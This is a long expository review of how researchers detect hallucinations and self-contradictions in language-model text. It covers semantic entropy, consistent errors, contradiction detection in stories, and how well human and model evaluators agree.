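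The rates in the table measure how often a model wrote something incompatible with a sentence when it had to produce that sentence again. ChatGPT did this for about one in six sentences. The description contains only one version of each sentence, which may be the correct one, so the rates don't measure how often sentences in the same description contradict each other. Mündler and colleagues leave contradictions between different parts of a text for future work, but those are the only contradictions that Farrell's students could have found.

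### Semantic entropy

With more than two answers, a researcher can measure how much they disagree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, ask a model the same question about ten times, changing only the random numbers that determine its choice of words. They then group the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer to a question about France's capital. Two answers belong in one group if each implies the other. The semantic entropy of a question x is

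SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

where the sum runs over the groups c, and P(c | x) is the probability that the model's answer falls in group c. In the simplest version, this is just the share of the answers in that group.

Suppose a model answers ten times when asked when the library opened. Six answers say 1931, three say 1913 and one says 1921. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

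If all ten answers gave different years, the semantic entropy would be ln 10, or about 2.30. It would be 0 if all ten said 1931, however much the wording varied, and also if all ten said 1913. The calculation uses only the answers, so it doesn't show whether a year the model gives consistently is right.

The grouping can also cause false alarms. When Llama 2 answered a question about the launch of a British television service, some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the rule put them in separate groups. This raised the entropy even though the answers didn't conflict.

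Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on trivia, biology, arithmetic and other questions, using models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Its average AUROC was 0.79. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the three methods used for comparison scored between 0.69 and 0.70.

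Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for the wrong and arbitrary errors that their semantic entropy method is meant to catch. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes names the right variant and sometimes another. Kim and colleagues, whose paper shares an author, Yarin Gal, with the first, use the word only for persistent errors and would call the sotorasib error a semantic illusion.

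Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy doesn't help with errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data. They thought arbitrary errors were a large part of the problem in 2024, partly because their method did better than competing methods that could also detect other kinds of error.

Later results suggest that the gap matters more than this. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) collected wrong answers that models repeated with the same meaning in all of 15 further attempts. Semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. Semantic entropy can do worse than chance because a repeated error has an entropy of about zero, while some correct answers vary a little and are therefore rated more likely to be wrong.

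Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes from the Qwen and Llama families. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more, so repeated errors made up a larger share of the total. Different models seldom made the same repeated errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a repeated error, Llama 3.1 70B repeatedly made the same error on only 9.6%. Asking another model may therefore reveal a problem that asking the same model again would miss.

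Common misconceptions are particularly hard to detect. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy scored only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. The models had apparently learned the same mistakes and stated them confidently.

In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested the method on newer models for the bank BNY. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62 on seven sets of tasks. Depending on the set, 39% to 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations had all their answers in one group, which makes the entropy zero.

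The 99% probably overstates how consistent the models were. It comes from summaries of invented financial texts, and Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by a numerical measure of similarity instead of testing whether each implied the other. Two summaries that differ only in one figure could easily end up in the same group. A more finely graded measure of the same similarities scored 0.75 on GPT-5.4's summaries, compared with 0.49 for the standard method, so the answers contained some useful variation. Still, the low scores make it hard to rely on the 2024 average for newer models and different tasks.

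### Consistent and correct

Models can be reliably wrong, so it makes sense to measure consistency and correctness separately. In *Rethinking Hallucinations* (EACL 2026), Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi do this with multiple-choice questions and 16 open models. They change details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the order of the options or of the examples in the prompt. They count a model as consistent on a question if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt have at least an 80% chance of getting the same answer.

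This gives three groups: questions the model consistently gets right, questions it consistently gets wrong, and questions where its answer depends too much on the prompt. Ganesh and colleagues put the last group under "randomness" even when the model answers the standard prompt correctly, because a small change to the prompt could produce a wrong answer.

One question is about treating a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B changed its answer when the researchers shuffled the options. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which was further trained to follow instructions, kept choosing tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy. An ordinary test would count one error for each model. A doctor who asked the first model again might notice a problem, but asking the second again would make its dangerous answer look more certain.

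Models can differ in this way even when their accuracy is similar. On Med-HALT, the medical test that includes this question, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct each answered correctly about 35% of the time. Changing the prompt changed Llama 2's answer on about 60% of the questions and Llama 3's on 31%. On TruthfulQA, most errors were consistent. For instance, Llama 3 8B Instruct repeatedly named Rosa Parks as the first person in the civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier.

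Ganesh and colleagues also tried four ways of detecting hallucinations on three sets of questions. Average scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 combinations, but between right and wrong answers in only six. The researchers conclude that these methods detect consistency, not correctness. That is a little too strong, since scores did differ by correctness in half of the combinations, but it fits the results for semantic entropy. The models are also fairly old and small, and people rarely give chatbots a list of options.

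Consistency can mean giving the same answer when a prompt is repeated, which Farquhar and colleagues test, or when it is altered, which Ganesh and colleagues test. A model could give the same answer ten times to one wording and a different answer to another, so a semantic entropy of zero doesn't prove that its answer is stable across wordings.

### Are false answers more coherent?

Searching for contradictions would be even less useful if false answers were more coherent than true ones. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) report in *Confabulation* that they are, and suggest that this makes hallucinations potentially valuable, but their evidence is weaker than these claims imply.

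In three collections of conversations, each reply had a label such as "hallucination". A program trained to recognize stories on Reddit estimated how story-like each reply was, from 0 to 1. The hallucinated replies scored higher in all three collections, with averages of 0.62 against 0.52, 0.66 against 0.56, and 0.66 against 0.64.

Another program rated how well each conversation held together. More story-like replies tended to get higher coherence ratings, but the connection was extremely weak (pseudo R² = 0.004). Sui and colleagues didn't directly compare the coherence of hallucinated and truthful replies. With a connection this weak, hallucinated replies could be more story-like on average without being any more coherent.

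The data also don't quite fit the question. In these collections, a hallucination is often a reply that goes beyond a supplied text, so it may be true. In the largest collection, people wrote the original replies. A general coherence rating also doesn't measure contradictions specifically, so a reply that contradicts itself could still score well.

A better reason to expect consistent falsehoods is that a language model chooses each new word to fit the words before it, including its own mistakes. Kim and colleagues describe how an error can "snowball" as a model elaborates on a false premise. Suppose a library opened in 1931, but a model writes "The library opened in 1913". The model is then more likely to put the library's hundredth birthday in 2013 than in 2031, because 2013 fits its earlier mistake.

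### Truth in a story

An evaluator of fiction has much less to check. When a story says that a man hesitates at a front door, no real event can prove it wrong, because the author invented the scene and isn't claiming that it happened. Details such as Sherlock Holmes's address are true in the story because the author wrote them.

A contradiction in fiction therefore need not involve a false statement about the world, whereas two birth dates for one person in an encyclopedia prove that at least one is false. Conan Doyle gave Holmes's friend Dr Watson a war wound in the shoulder in one novel and in the leg in the next. No army record could show which is right, because Watson exists only in the stories, and they disagree. A reader can still reasonably call this a mistake.

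A contradiction in a story isn't always a mistake. A narrator may be lying, or a character may remember an event differently from how an earlier chapter described it. An evaluator has to consider whether the story gives a reason for a contradiction before marking it as an error.

Sui and colleagues describe Walter Fisher's theory of storytelling, which separates a story's internal consistency from its "fidelity", or how well it fits what the audience knows about reality and other stories. Readers' knowledge matters because no story explains everything, and one set in Rome doesn't have to mention that Rome is in Italy. If its hero walked from the Colosseum to the beach in five minutes, many readers would object because the sea is more than 20 kilometres away, even though no two sentences in the story would contradict each other. In a fantasy, the author could put the sea closer to the city.

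An evaluator who has the prompt can also check whether the story follows it. Farrell asked ChatGPT for stories of about 1,800 words, and all six were shorter, ranging from 1,317 to 1,626 words. The students couldn't have noticed, because they saw only excerpts and didn't have the prompts. If ChatGPT had set a story in Milan when Farrell had asked for Naples, they couldn't have noticed that either, and the story could still have been entirely consistent.

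This explains why Farrell could relabel his students' hallucinations so easily. The students had no source, prompt or internet, so they could check a sentence only against the rest of the excerpt or their own knowledge, and their own knowledge would rarely settle a claim about invented people. Most of the errors they could confidently identify would therefore be contradictions, even if they labeled them hallucinations.

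Even under these conditions, the two labels don't cover quite the same errors. The student who objected to Moravia's level-crossing keeper probably wasn't complaining about a conflict with another sentence. She was mistaken, but a similar objection to the five-minute walk to the beach would be correct. An evaluator who looked only for self-contradictions would have no label for that error.

### News, medicine and law

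Farrell doesn't limit his advice to fiction, but in most factual writing, readers can't find the important errors by comparing sentences. The news summary with the wrong year for the Ebola vaccine's approval can be free of contradictions. An evaluator could find the error in seconds by checking the original report, but she has no reason to check it if her only instruction is to look for self-contradictions.

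In medicine, an error can be harder to see when a summary contains less information. In the summary Reiter describes, a careful reader will notice that the father's colon cancer conflicts with the patient's supposedly clear family history. If the program had left out the father, the summary would be consistent but more dangerous, because nothing in it would prompt a doctor to question the family history. A recommendation to give tetracycline to a pregnant woman is also dangerous, and it can be clear, well organized and free of contradictions.

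Legal citations are perhaps the clearest example of hallucination without self-contradiction. A model can invent a court decision and give it a plausible name, date and outcome that all agree with each other. Asking the model again may not expose the invention, so a lawyer has to search the court records to find out whether the case exists. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on questions about citations, an entropy measure of the model's confidence tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones, and recommends looking citations up externally. On Pawar and colleagues' set of finance and law questions, standard semantic entropy scored 0.51 with GPT-5.4, about the same as chance.

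## How often are self-contradictions noticed, and do they point to a machine?

Some hallucinations produce a self-contradiction, but this helps evaluators only if they notice it. They may miss it even when the two statements are side by side. For example, only two of Farrell's 68 translators objected to a doorbell that rings just after a man knocks.

In Scarecrow, Dou and colleagues scored each evaluator against the other nine. Precision for self-contradiction averaged 51% and recall only 9%.

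The evaluators' written explanations suggest why recall was so low. To explain a repetition, one of them wrote "Duplication". Self-contradictions needed longer explanations, such as "How can they end up with a title if they lost in the finale?" To see that conflict, a reader has to work out that a team that loses the final doesn't win the title. Dou and colleagues consider self-contradictions less obvious at first glance than other errors.

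### How many readers would it take?

Suppose every reader has a 9% chance of noticing a given self-contradiction, whatever the other readers do. The chance that n readers all miss it is 0.91ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them notices it is

1 − 0.91ⁿ

For this to reach 90%, n must be at least ln 0.1 / ln 0.91 ≈ 24.4, so 25 readers are needed. Ten readers, the number Dou and colleagues used, would catch about 61%. At their rate of $3.50 per reader, 25 readers would cost $87.50 per paragraph.

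The calculation is rough, partly because some contradictions are much easier to see than others. If half of them had a 17% chance of being noticed by any one reader and half had a 1% chance, the average would still be 9%. But 25 readers would catch 99% of the easy ones and only 22% of the hard ones, or about 61% overall. Catching 90% of all the contradictions would take about 160 readers.

The other difficulty is that the answer key was only the pooled marks of the other nine evaluators. Some of those marks were probably false alarms that no careful reader would repeat, which makes an evaluator's recall look worse than it is. If half of the words in the pool were false alarms and she repeated none of them, her recall on the real contradictions would be 18%, and 12 readers would be enough. But the pool also omits any contradiction that all nine missed, which makes her recall look better than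 it is. And because the scores count words, two readers who notice the same contradiction but highlight different words can appear to disagree.

So 25 is a reasonable guess, but the number could be anywhere from about a dozen to well over a hundred. More readers also raise more false alarms, which someone has to sort out. A program that Dou and colleagues trained on the marks found more self-contradictions than a single person did, with a recall of 23%, but its precision was only 8%.

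### Why the worst model contradicted itself least

In Scarecrow, better models did not always contradict themselves less. GPT-2 Small, the smallest and weakest model, had fewer self-contradictions than most or all of the others. The text written by journalists had few self-contradictions.

Dou and colleagues think GPT-2 Small wrote too incoherently to contradict itself. It would have had to make a clear point and then reverse it, and it rarely made a clear point. Evaluators instead marked many incoherent and off-topic passages in its paragraphs. A ranking based only on self-contradictions might have placed GPT-2 Small, the worst model, near the top.

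### Recipes and long stories

Contradictions are also easier to check in some kinds of text. In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) had students play a game in which a passage begins with human writing and usually switches to machine-generated text. Players saw one sentence at a time and stopped when they thought the machine had taken over. They earned five points for choosing the first machine-generated sentence, one point fewer for each sentence they were late, and nothing if they stopped too early. Over about 21,600 rounds, they chose exactly the right sentence 23% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

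Machine-written text was somewhat easier to detect in recipes than in news articles or stories. Dugan and colleagues suggest this is because each recipe opened with a list of ingredients. If a later step uses cream that isn't on the list, a machine probably wrote that step.

This is plausible, but the reasons players gave only partly support it. They cited a contradiction with another sentence in 16% of their choices for recipes, 13% for stories and 10% for news. Violations of common sense varied much more, at 26% for recipes and 10% each for stories and news. A typical example is an instruction to crack the eggs after whisking them. Players may also have counted some missing ingredients as violations of common sense, since the two reasons overlap.

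An ingredient list makes contradictions easier to notice because the reader knows where to look. In a story, any sentence could conflict with any earlier one, so a text of n sentences has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare, which is 45 pairs for ten sentences and 124,750 for 500. Readers rely on memory instead of comparing every pair, and they tend to remember the plot and forget details such as which arm was in a sling.

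*ContraDoc* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023) cites psychological research from the early 1990s in which people struggled to find contradictions in unfamiliar, informative texts, especially when the conflicting statements were far apart.

In long machine-generated stories, a fact and the later passage that contradicts it are often far apart. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this distance. The average gap was 31% of the story's length for contradictions about geography and 30% for those about dates and seasons. In a story of 9,000 words, that is about 2,700 words, or more than ten minutes' reading. Confusions of perspective, such as a switch from "I" to "he", had an average gap of only 5%.

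### Readers who look for nothing else

Scarecrow's evaluators had ten labels to think about. Readers do much better when they only have to look for contradictions and the text is short. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) tested this with 414 short stories, mostly old fairy tales, myths and legends, averaging 731 words. Half contain a planted error.

Ahuja and colleagues planted contradictions in human-written stories. They had a language model pick a fact from a story's first act and rewrite the story as if that fact were false, then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. In one result, refugees walk along a road on a late October afternoon, and a few paragraphs later the same road has morning mist and blooming branches. At least three people checked each planted error, and the researchers kept it only if most of the checkers agreed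 it was real.

Nine undergraduates studying English then judged 50 of the stories, with three readers for each. They recognized 64% of the flawed stories, and 84% of the stories they called flawed were. Their accuracy was 76%, but it fell to 68% when Ahuja and colleagues also required them to point to the right sentences. If half of the sample was flawed, the students located the planted error in only about 48% of the flawed stories, and in about another 16% they called the story flawed but pointed to the wrong sentences.

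Two experts did better still in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025), a study of programs that look up documents before they answer a question. The experts saw only material with planted contradictions. They marked 84 of 100 contradictions within one document or between two, but just 17 of 40 in which two documents conflict only in light of a third.

Li, Guo and colleagues found a far lower detection rate with two professional web novelists. A model had inserted 1,000 errors in 200 stories, and the novelists found between 14% and 17% of them, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. They did best on inconsistent characters, at 24%, and worst on factual details such as names, numbers and appearances, at 7%.

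This result probably reflects hurried reading more than what a novelist can notice, though the researchers take it as a sign that software is better than experts at the task. The novelists earned a dollar a story, and each finished all 200 in two days. If they worked eight hours a day, they had less than five minutes for each story, including the time to write down both quotations, a label and an explanation for every error.

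### Models as evaluators

Ahuja and colleagues gave language models the same task and also tested them on a harder set of 200 fairy tales averaging 2,703 words. Guessing would score about 50% on either set.

| Evaluator | Accuracy on short stories | Accuracy on longer stories |
|---|---|---|
| English students | 76% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 56% |
| o1 | 70% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 64% | 56% |
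| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 53% |

The best model did as well as the students on short stories, but every model was close to guessing on the longer ones, which are still much shorter than a novel. Extra reasoning didn't reliably help. At its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini scored 63% on the short stories and 45% on the longer ones. When the students made mistakes, it was mostly because they overlooked details, while the models often reported contradictions that weren't there.

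These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Results on ContraDoc have the same limitation, but they cover more kinds of text. Li, Raheja and Kumar took news reports, stories and Wikipedia articles, up to about 2,200 tokens long, and had GPT-4 write statements that contradict them. They inserted these statements into the texts or replaced the original statements with them, and people checked the results. The set has 449 documents with a contradiction and 442 without. In 155 of the 449, the two contradictory statements are more than four sentences apart.

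*ContraDoc* (2023) tested four models on detecting self-contradictions in documents. GPT-4 did best and could outperform people, but it was still unreliable. The models were better at detecting contradictions about facts than those about feelings or opinions. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026), GPT-4o recognized 79% of ContraDoc's contradictory documents but also flagged 30% of the documents without contradictions.

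That false-alarm rate matters more outside the test, where contradictions are rarer. Suppose only 5% of a publisher's articles contradict themselves. The share of GPT-4o's flags that are correct would then be

(0.05 × 0.79) / (0.05 × 0.79 + 0.95 × 0.30) ≈ 0.12

An editor would have to check about eight articles to find one real contradiction.

The checker that Li, Guo and colleagues built raises fewer false alarms. It uses o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, to search a story for one category of error at a time, and it must quote both conflicting passages. On the 1,000 planted errors, its precision was 88% and its recall was 55%.

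Newer systems still have trouble with long texts. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) had a model judge stories of up to 100,000 words. The number of contradictions it reported per 10,000 words fell by roughly 40% when the stories grew from 20,000 to 50,000 words, and by a similar proportion again at 100,000. The number fell because the judge missed more contradictions, not because the writing had become more consistent.

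Wan and Chen's remedy is to put a marker about 10,000 words before the end of the text. The judge reads everything but reports a contradiction only if the second of the two statements comes after the marker. This keeps the amount of text to be searched roughly constant. An evaluator could do the same with a novel, chapter by chapter.

### How often do models contradict themselves?

Li, Guo and colleagues asked models to write stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words from 2,000 prompts and ran their checker on the results. These are some of the scores:

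| Model | Reported errors per 10,000 words | Average length in words | Reported errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o made the same number of errors per story, but only because GPT-4o's stories fell short of the requested length and were about a seventh as long as GPT-5's. Errors about facts, details and the order of events were the most common. Most models made more errors when given only a brief premise than when given a beginning, an outline or an ending.

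The GPT-4o figure helps in judging Farrell's experiments because he used a slightly earlier version of the same model. His six ChatGPT stories came to roughly 9,000 words. At GPT-4o's rate, the checker would report fewer than one error in all six. Even if it misses nearly half of the errors, as it did in the test with planted ones, the six stories would contain only one or two. That fits the single clear contradiction in the stories the translators read. Such a low rate would make self-contradiction hard to use as a clue in short fiction.

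But these rates depend heavily on the judge. Wan and Chen adapted the same test for newer models and got much higher numbers. When GPT-5.6 Luna wrote a story of about 10,000 words in one go, their judge counted 8.0 contradictions per 10,000 words. The rate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 9.3. Li, Guo and colleagues' software counts each type of error at most once per story. Counted that way, GPT-5.6 Luna's rate is 5.4, which is still 48 times GPT-5's. Wan and Chen's judge probably counts many things as contradictions that the other judge doesn't, since the newer model is unlikely to be 48 times worse. Only comparisons made with the same judge therefore mean much.

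One such comparison suggests that models contradict themselves partly because they lose track of what they have written. In Wan and Chen's system, a model writes one chapter at a time and then updates a record of where each character is, what has happened and which plot threads are unresolved. With this record, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate fell from 9.3 to 6.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 8.0 to 6.8. With an ordinary running summary instead, GPT-5.6 Luna's rate was slightly lower, at 6.7.

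### Contradictions that are not mistakes

A judge can reach a high count by treating every apparent conflict as an error. Ahuja and colleagues tested a program that compared sentences two at a time, without the rest of the story as context. It flagged all the flawed stories and nearly all the sound ones, but it almost never found the planted error.

Context can show that an apparent contradiction isn't an error. One of the stories is a Norwegian tale in which a visitor's white bear chases a pack of trolls out of Halvor's house. A year later, a troll asks Halvor whether he still has his "big cat". He replies that she is under the stove and now has seven kittens, all fiercer than she is. Halvor is bluffing to keep the trolls away, so his false answer isn't a mistake in the story. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported a problem with who owned the house and the bear, but missed the planted error, in which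 the trolls can't find their usual feast although the table is full of food.

Models also misjudged how much time had passed, or treated magic in a fairy tale as a logical error. In one story, a character who refuses to try on any suit more than once then tries on several different suits. Claude called this a contradiction, but the character is consistent as long as he tries on each suit only once.

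Irony and unreliable narrators cause similar problems. A character who steps into a storm and remarks on the lovely weather hasn't contradicted the description of the rain. A narrator who swears he was at home, and later describes the inside of the victim's house, may be revealing his lie as the author intended. Li, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their checker doesn't distinguish deliberate contradictions from errors.

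Some of their examples are doubtful for this reason. In one, a very shy student named Sarah stands up and loudly calls herself the most amazing person in the school. Her classmates are "completely surprised by this unexpected behavior", so the story presents it as out of character. In another, a patient is named Michael Johnson in a hospital file but Robert Wilson on his identity card. That could be a slip or the start of a story about a stolen identity, and a reader would have to read on to find out.

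People also change their opinions. ContraDoc's annotation guide illustrates a contradiction of opinion with a doctor who calls a project a breakthrough in one statement, but in another dislikes it and thinks it had no impact. If months passed between the two, he may have changed his mind. The guide's example of a causal contradiction is a door that opens after someone slams it, though this sometimes happens with real doors.

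Ahuja and colleagues define a continuity error formally. Let F be the set of statements that are true in a story and φ one of them. Then φ is an error if the other statements imply that it is false:

F without φ ⇒ not φ

This works when the text states both sides of the conflict, but often the text states only one. In the film *Citizen Kane*, reporters try to learn the meaning of Kane's last word, although he seems to have died alone. This is a contradiction only if the viewer assumes that nobody hears the last words of a man who dies alone. Ahuja and colleagues therefore extend the definition to include readers' beliefs about the real world, as long as the story gives no reason to doubt them. That seems right, but it means readers with different beliefs can disagree about whether a story contradicts itself. In the film, a butler also says he heard the word, so a viewer who remembers him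 may see no error.

### Human authors do it too

Other fiction has lapses like Dr Watson's war wound, whose location changes. In the first edition of *Don Quixote*, Sancho Panza's donkey disappears and later returns, both without explanation. Cervantes jokes about this in the second part, where Sancho suggests that the historian was wrong or the printer careless. Readers have long laughed at Robinson Crusoe for taking off his clothes to swim to a wreck and then filling his pockets with biscuits, although he soon explains that he had kept his breeches on.

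These are famous books, and people have had centuries to search them, so they don't show how common such errors are. Wikipedia's editors put a warning label on articles that contradict themselves, and Li, Raheja and Kumar mention that Hsu and colleagues built a dataset from articles with that label. This shows that human writers contradict themselves in factual prose too. But a count of labeled articles would measure how often editors notice contradictions, not how often they occur.

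Ahuja and colleagues accidentally found real errors in some published stories. Models sometimes reported contradictions in the unaltered stories, which the researchers had assumed were sound. Annotators checked these reports and agreed with eight of 37 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four of 17 from o3-mini.

Machines may contradict themselves more often than people do. In Dugan and colleagues' game, players who gave a contradiction as their reason for suspecting a machine earned 2.53 points on average, compared with 2.08 overall and 1.78 for those who cited grammar. Contradiction was one of the better clues, at least for models of the GPT-2 generation. But Farrell's students reported self-contradictions at almost the same rate in Moravia's story as in ChatGPT's.

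The most direct comparison comes from Ahuja and colleagues, who asked several models to retell classic short stories in a modern setting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a second step to check its findings, reported a continuity error in 14% of the originals. For the retellings, the rate ranged from 27% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 53% for GPT-4o-mini. Errors were also reported in at least 45% of fairy tale summaries, compared with 31% of the original tales. In one original, a dragon begins a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. A model's summary leaves out the brothers, so the dragon goes straight from his sleep to the chase.

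The modern retellings were a hard test because a talking horse needs no explanation in a fairy tale but does in a present-day city. A model that keeps the horse without having any character react to it creates a problem that the original tale didn't have. Stories written from scratch might show a smaller difference.

Even if the figures hold more generally, they make a contradiction a weak clue to the author. Suppose an evaluator has equal numbers of human and machine stories, and this detector flags one. The probability that a machine wrote it is between

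0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14) ≈ 66% and 0.53 / (0.53 + 0.14) ≈ 79%

If machines wrote only one story in ten, the probability that a flagged story is by a machine drops to between 18% and 30%, so a human is more likely to have written it.

The absence of a contradiction is even weaker evidence about whether a machine wrote a text. The detector found nothing wrong with 47% to 73% of the machine retellings. GPT-5's much longer stories averaged 0.09 reported errors each, so Li, Guo and colleagues' checker found none in at least 91% of them.

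## What should evaluators be asked to mark?

An evaluator who marks only self-contradictions will pass most of the false statements in a factual text, and will probably overlook many contradictions too. Going back to "hallucination" without a clear definition would bring back the old false positives. Researchers have at least three better options:

- Keep the word "hallucination" but define it strictly, for example as a false claim about the real world that the text presents as fact.
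- Follow Farrell and ask only for self-contradictions.
- Use several labels, each named after the check the evaluator makes. A passage can conflict with the text itself, with the prompt or source, or with the world. One more label covers passages she can't judge without looking something up.

### One paragraph, three sets of instructions

Suppose someone asks a program for a short scene about an imaginary boy, set in 2026, and gets this:

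> Otto was an only child. From five until supper he sat in the garden with a book about Pluto, the ninth planet, which Clyde Tombaugh discovered in 1903. By seven he was in a brown study. At eight his younger brother called him in to eat.

The paragraph has three errors. Astronomers reclassified Pluto as a dwarf planet in 2006, so it is no longer the ninth planet. Tombaugh discovered it in 1930, not in 1903, which was before he was born. The third error is the younger brother, because an only child can't have one. "Brown study" is an old expression for being lost in thought, so it isn't an error, but a reader who doesn't know it might take it for a room and wonder how Otto got indoors an hour before his brother called him.

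A careful evaluator might know that Pluto is no longer classified as a planet, but not when Tombaugh discovered it or what a "brown study" is. She would mark whatever seems to fit her instructions.

| Instructions | If she can't look anything up | If she can |
|---|---|---|
| Mark hallucinations, strictly defined | 1 error found, 2 missed, no false positives | 2 found, 1 missed, no false positives |
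| Mark self-contradictions | 1 found, 2 missed, 1 false positive | 1 found, 2 missed, no false positives |
| Use labels named after the check | 2 found, 1 left in doubt, no false positives | 3 found, none missed, no false positives |

Under the strict definition, she marks "the ninth planet" and, if she can search for it, "1903". The definition doesn't cover the younger brother, because Otto isn't real. It doesn't cover the brown study either, although a student given only the word "hallucination" could easily have marked it.

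When the evaluator looks for self-contradictions, she finds the brother. Without a dictionary, she also marks "brown study", because she takes it for a room and a boy can't be in a room and in the garden at once. Farrell's label can therefore produce the kind of false positive he hoped to avoid by dropping "hallucination".

When the labels are named after the check, the evaluator marks the brother as a conflict with the text and the ninth planet as a conflict with the world. She marks "1903" and the brown study as "can't tell", and looking them up in an encyclopedia and a dictionary then settles them.

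These labels do best partly because evaluators are asked to mark more kinds of error. If a researcher widened the definition of hallucination to include conflicts within the text, as *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* does, an evaluator with internet access would find all three errors. But they would all have the same label, so the researcher couldn't tell from the counts whether the program had contradicted itself or got its facts wrong.

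The evaluator also needs the prompt. If it had set the scene in 1990, "the ninth planet" would be correct.

### How well do people agree on hallucinations?

Evaluators overlook errors and disagree, so the choice of instructions also depends on how consistently people can apply them. Researchers often measure this consistency with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when two evaluators agree perfectly.

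The highest agreement between annotators comes from a strict definition of hallucination. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) describes a shared task, a contest in which teams build programs to solve the same problem. Two annotators labeled the responses of 17 language models. They counted an invented or unsupported claim about the real world as a hallucination only if the model presented it as fact. A wrong answer that expressed doubt counted as an ordinary error. The annotators' agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 across the models.

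This is good evidence that people can use the word consistently. But the annotators had verified answers and supporting evidence, which probably helped at least as much as the definition did. Evaluators of a short story can't be given the same help, because most of its sentences have no verified answer.

Agreement was a little lower in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), where annotators had to do more of the checking. They compared each answer with a reference and could search elsewhere if the reference wasn't enough to decide. Kappa was 0.81 on the 300 answers that two people labeled independently.

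People can also agree on types of hallucination after fairly little training. For *HalluVerse25* (2025), two native speakers of each language had a 45-minute training session and a written guide with examples. Their kappa was 0.72 for Arabic, 0.75 for English and 0.81 for Turkish. A later dataset, *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), reports kappas from 0.74 for Hindi to 0.83 for English. But in both cases, the annotators saw the original text next to a version that a language model had edited to add an error. They had to judge and name the change, which is much easier than finding an error in a text on its own.

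*SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) used a plainer question. The shared task, SHROOM, included 4,000 translations, paraphrases and dictionary definitions written by language models. Five crowd workers compared each one with a reference text and answered yes or no to "Does the following AI output only contain information supported by the Reference?"

The question avoids the word "hallucination" and states what to check, yet the workers split three to two on about 30% of the items, where one changed answer could reverse the majority. The disagreement doesn't seem to come from carelessness, since the researchers reviewed 200 answers from ten workers, including the five fastest, and could reconstruct a sensible reason for every one. In one case, the answer depended on whether "cigarette" means only tobacco or anything rolled up and smoked.

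Mickus and colleagues conclude that hallucination is a matter of degree. Another explanation is that "supported" is vague, and a rule about cigarettes would help only with cigarettes. Either way, the split items limit what a detector can achieve. A program that was right on every clear item and guessed on the rest would have an accuracy of

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85

The best entries scored between 0.81 and 0.85.

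Later editions asked for exact spans, which is harder. Annotators disagreed a great deal in Mu-SHROOM, the 2025 edition, which covered answers to questions in many languages. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest edition, in which models answer questions about photographs. Of the characters that anyone marked, 80 to 86% were marked by only one of the three annotators, according to *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), by one of the competing teams.

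Most of the marks could still be right, since each annotator may have caught different errors. Counting characters also exaggerates small differences, such as one person highlighting a whole sentence where another highlights a word. But the team did find correct statements among the marks. The definition covered anything "unsupported by or contradictory to" the image, and annotators had marked correct guesses about where a photograph was taken because nothing in the picture stated the place.

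### The case for self-contradiction

Farrell's label avoids much of this trouble because the evaluator needs no source, internet connection or expert knowledge. It works for text about invented people and about private events that no one else can check. Evaluators can also prove their marks by highlighting the two passages that conflict. If the instructions require this, a researcher can throw out many false positives in seconds.

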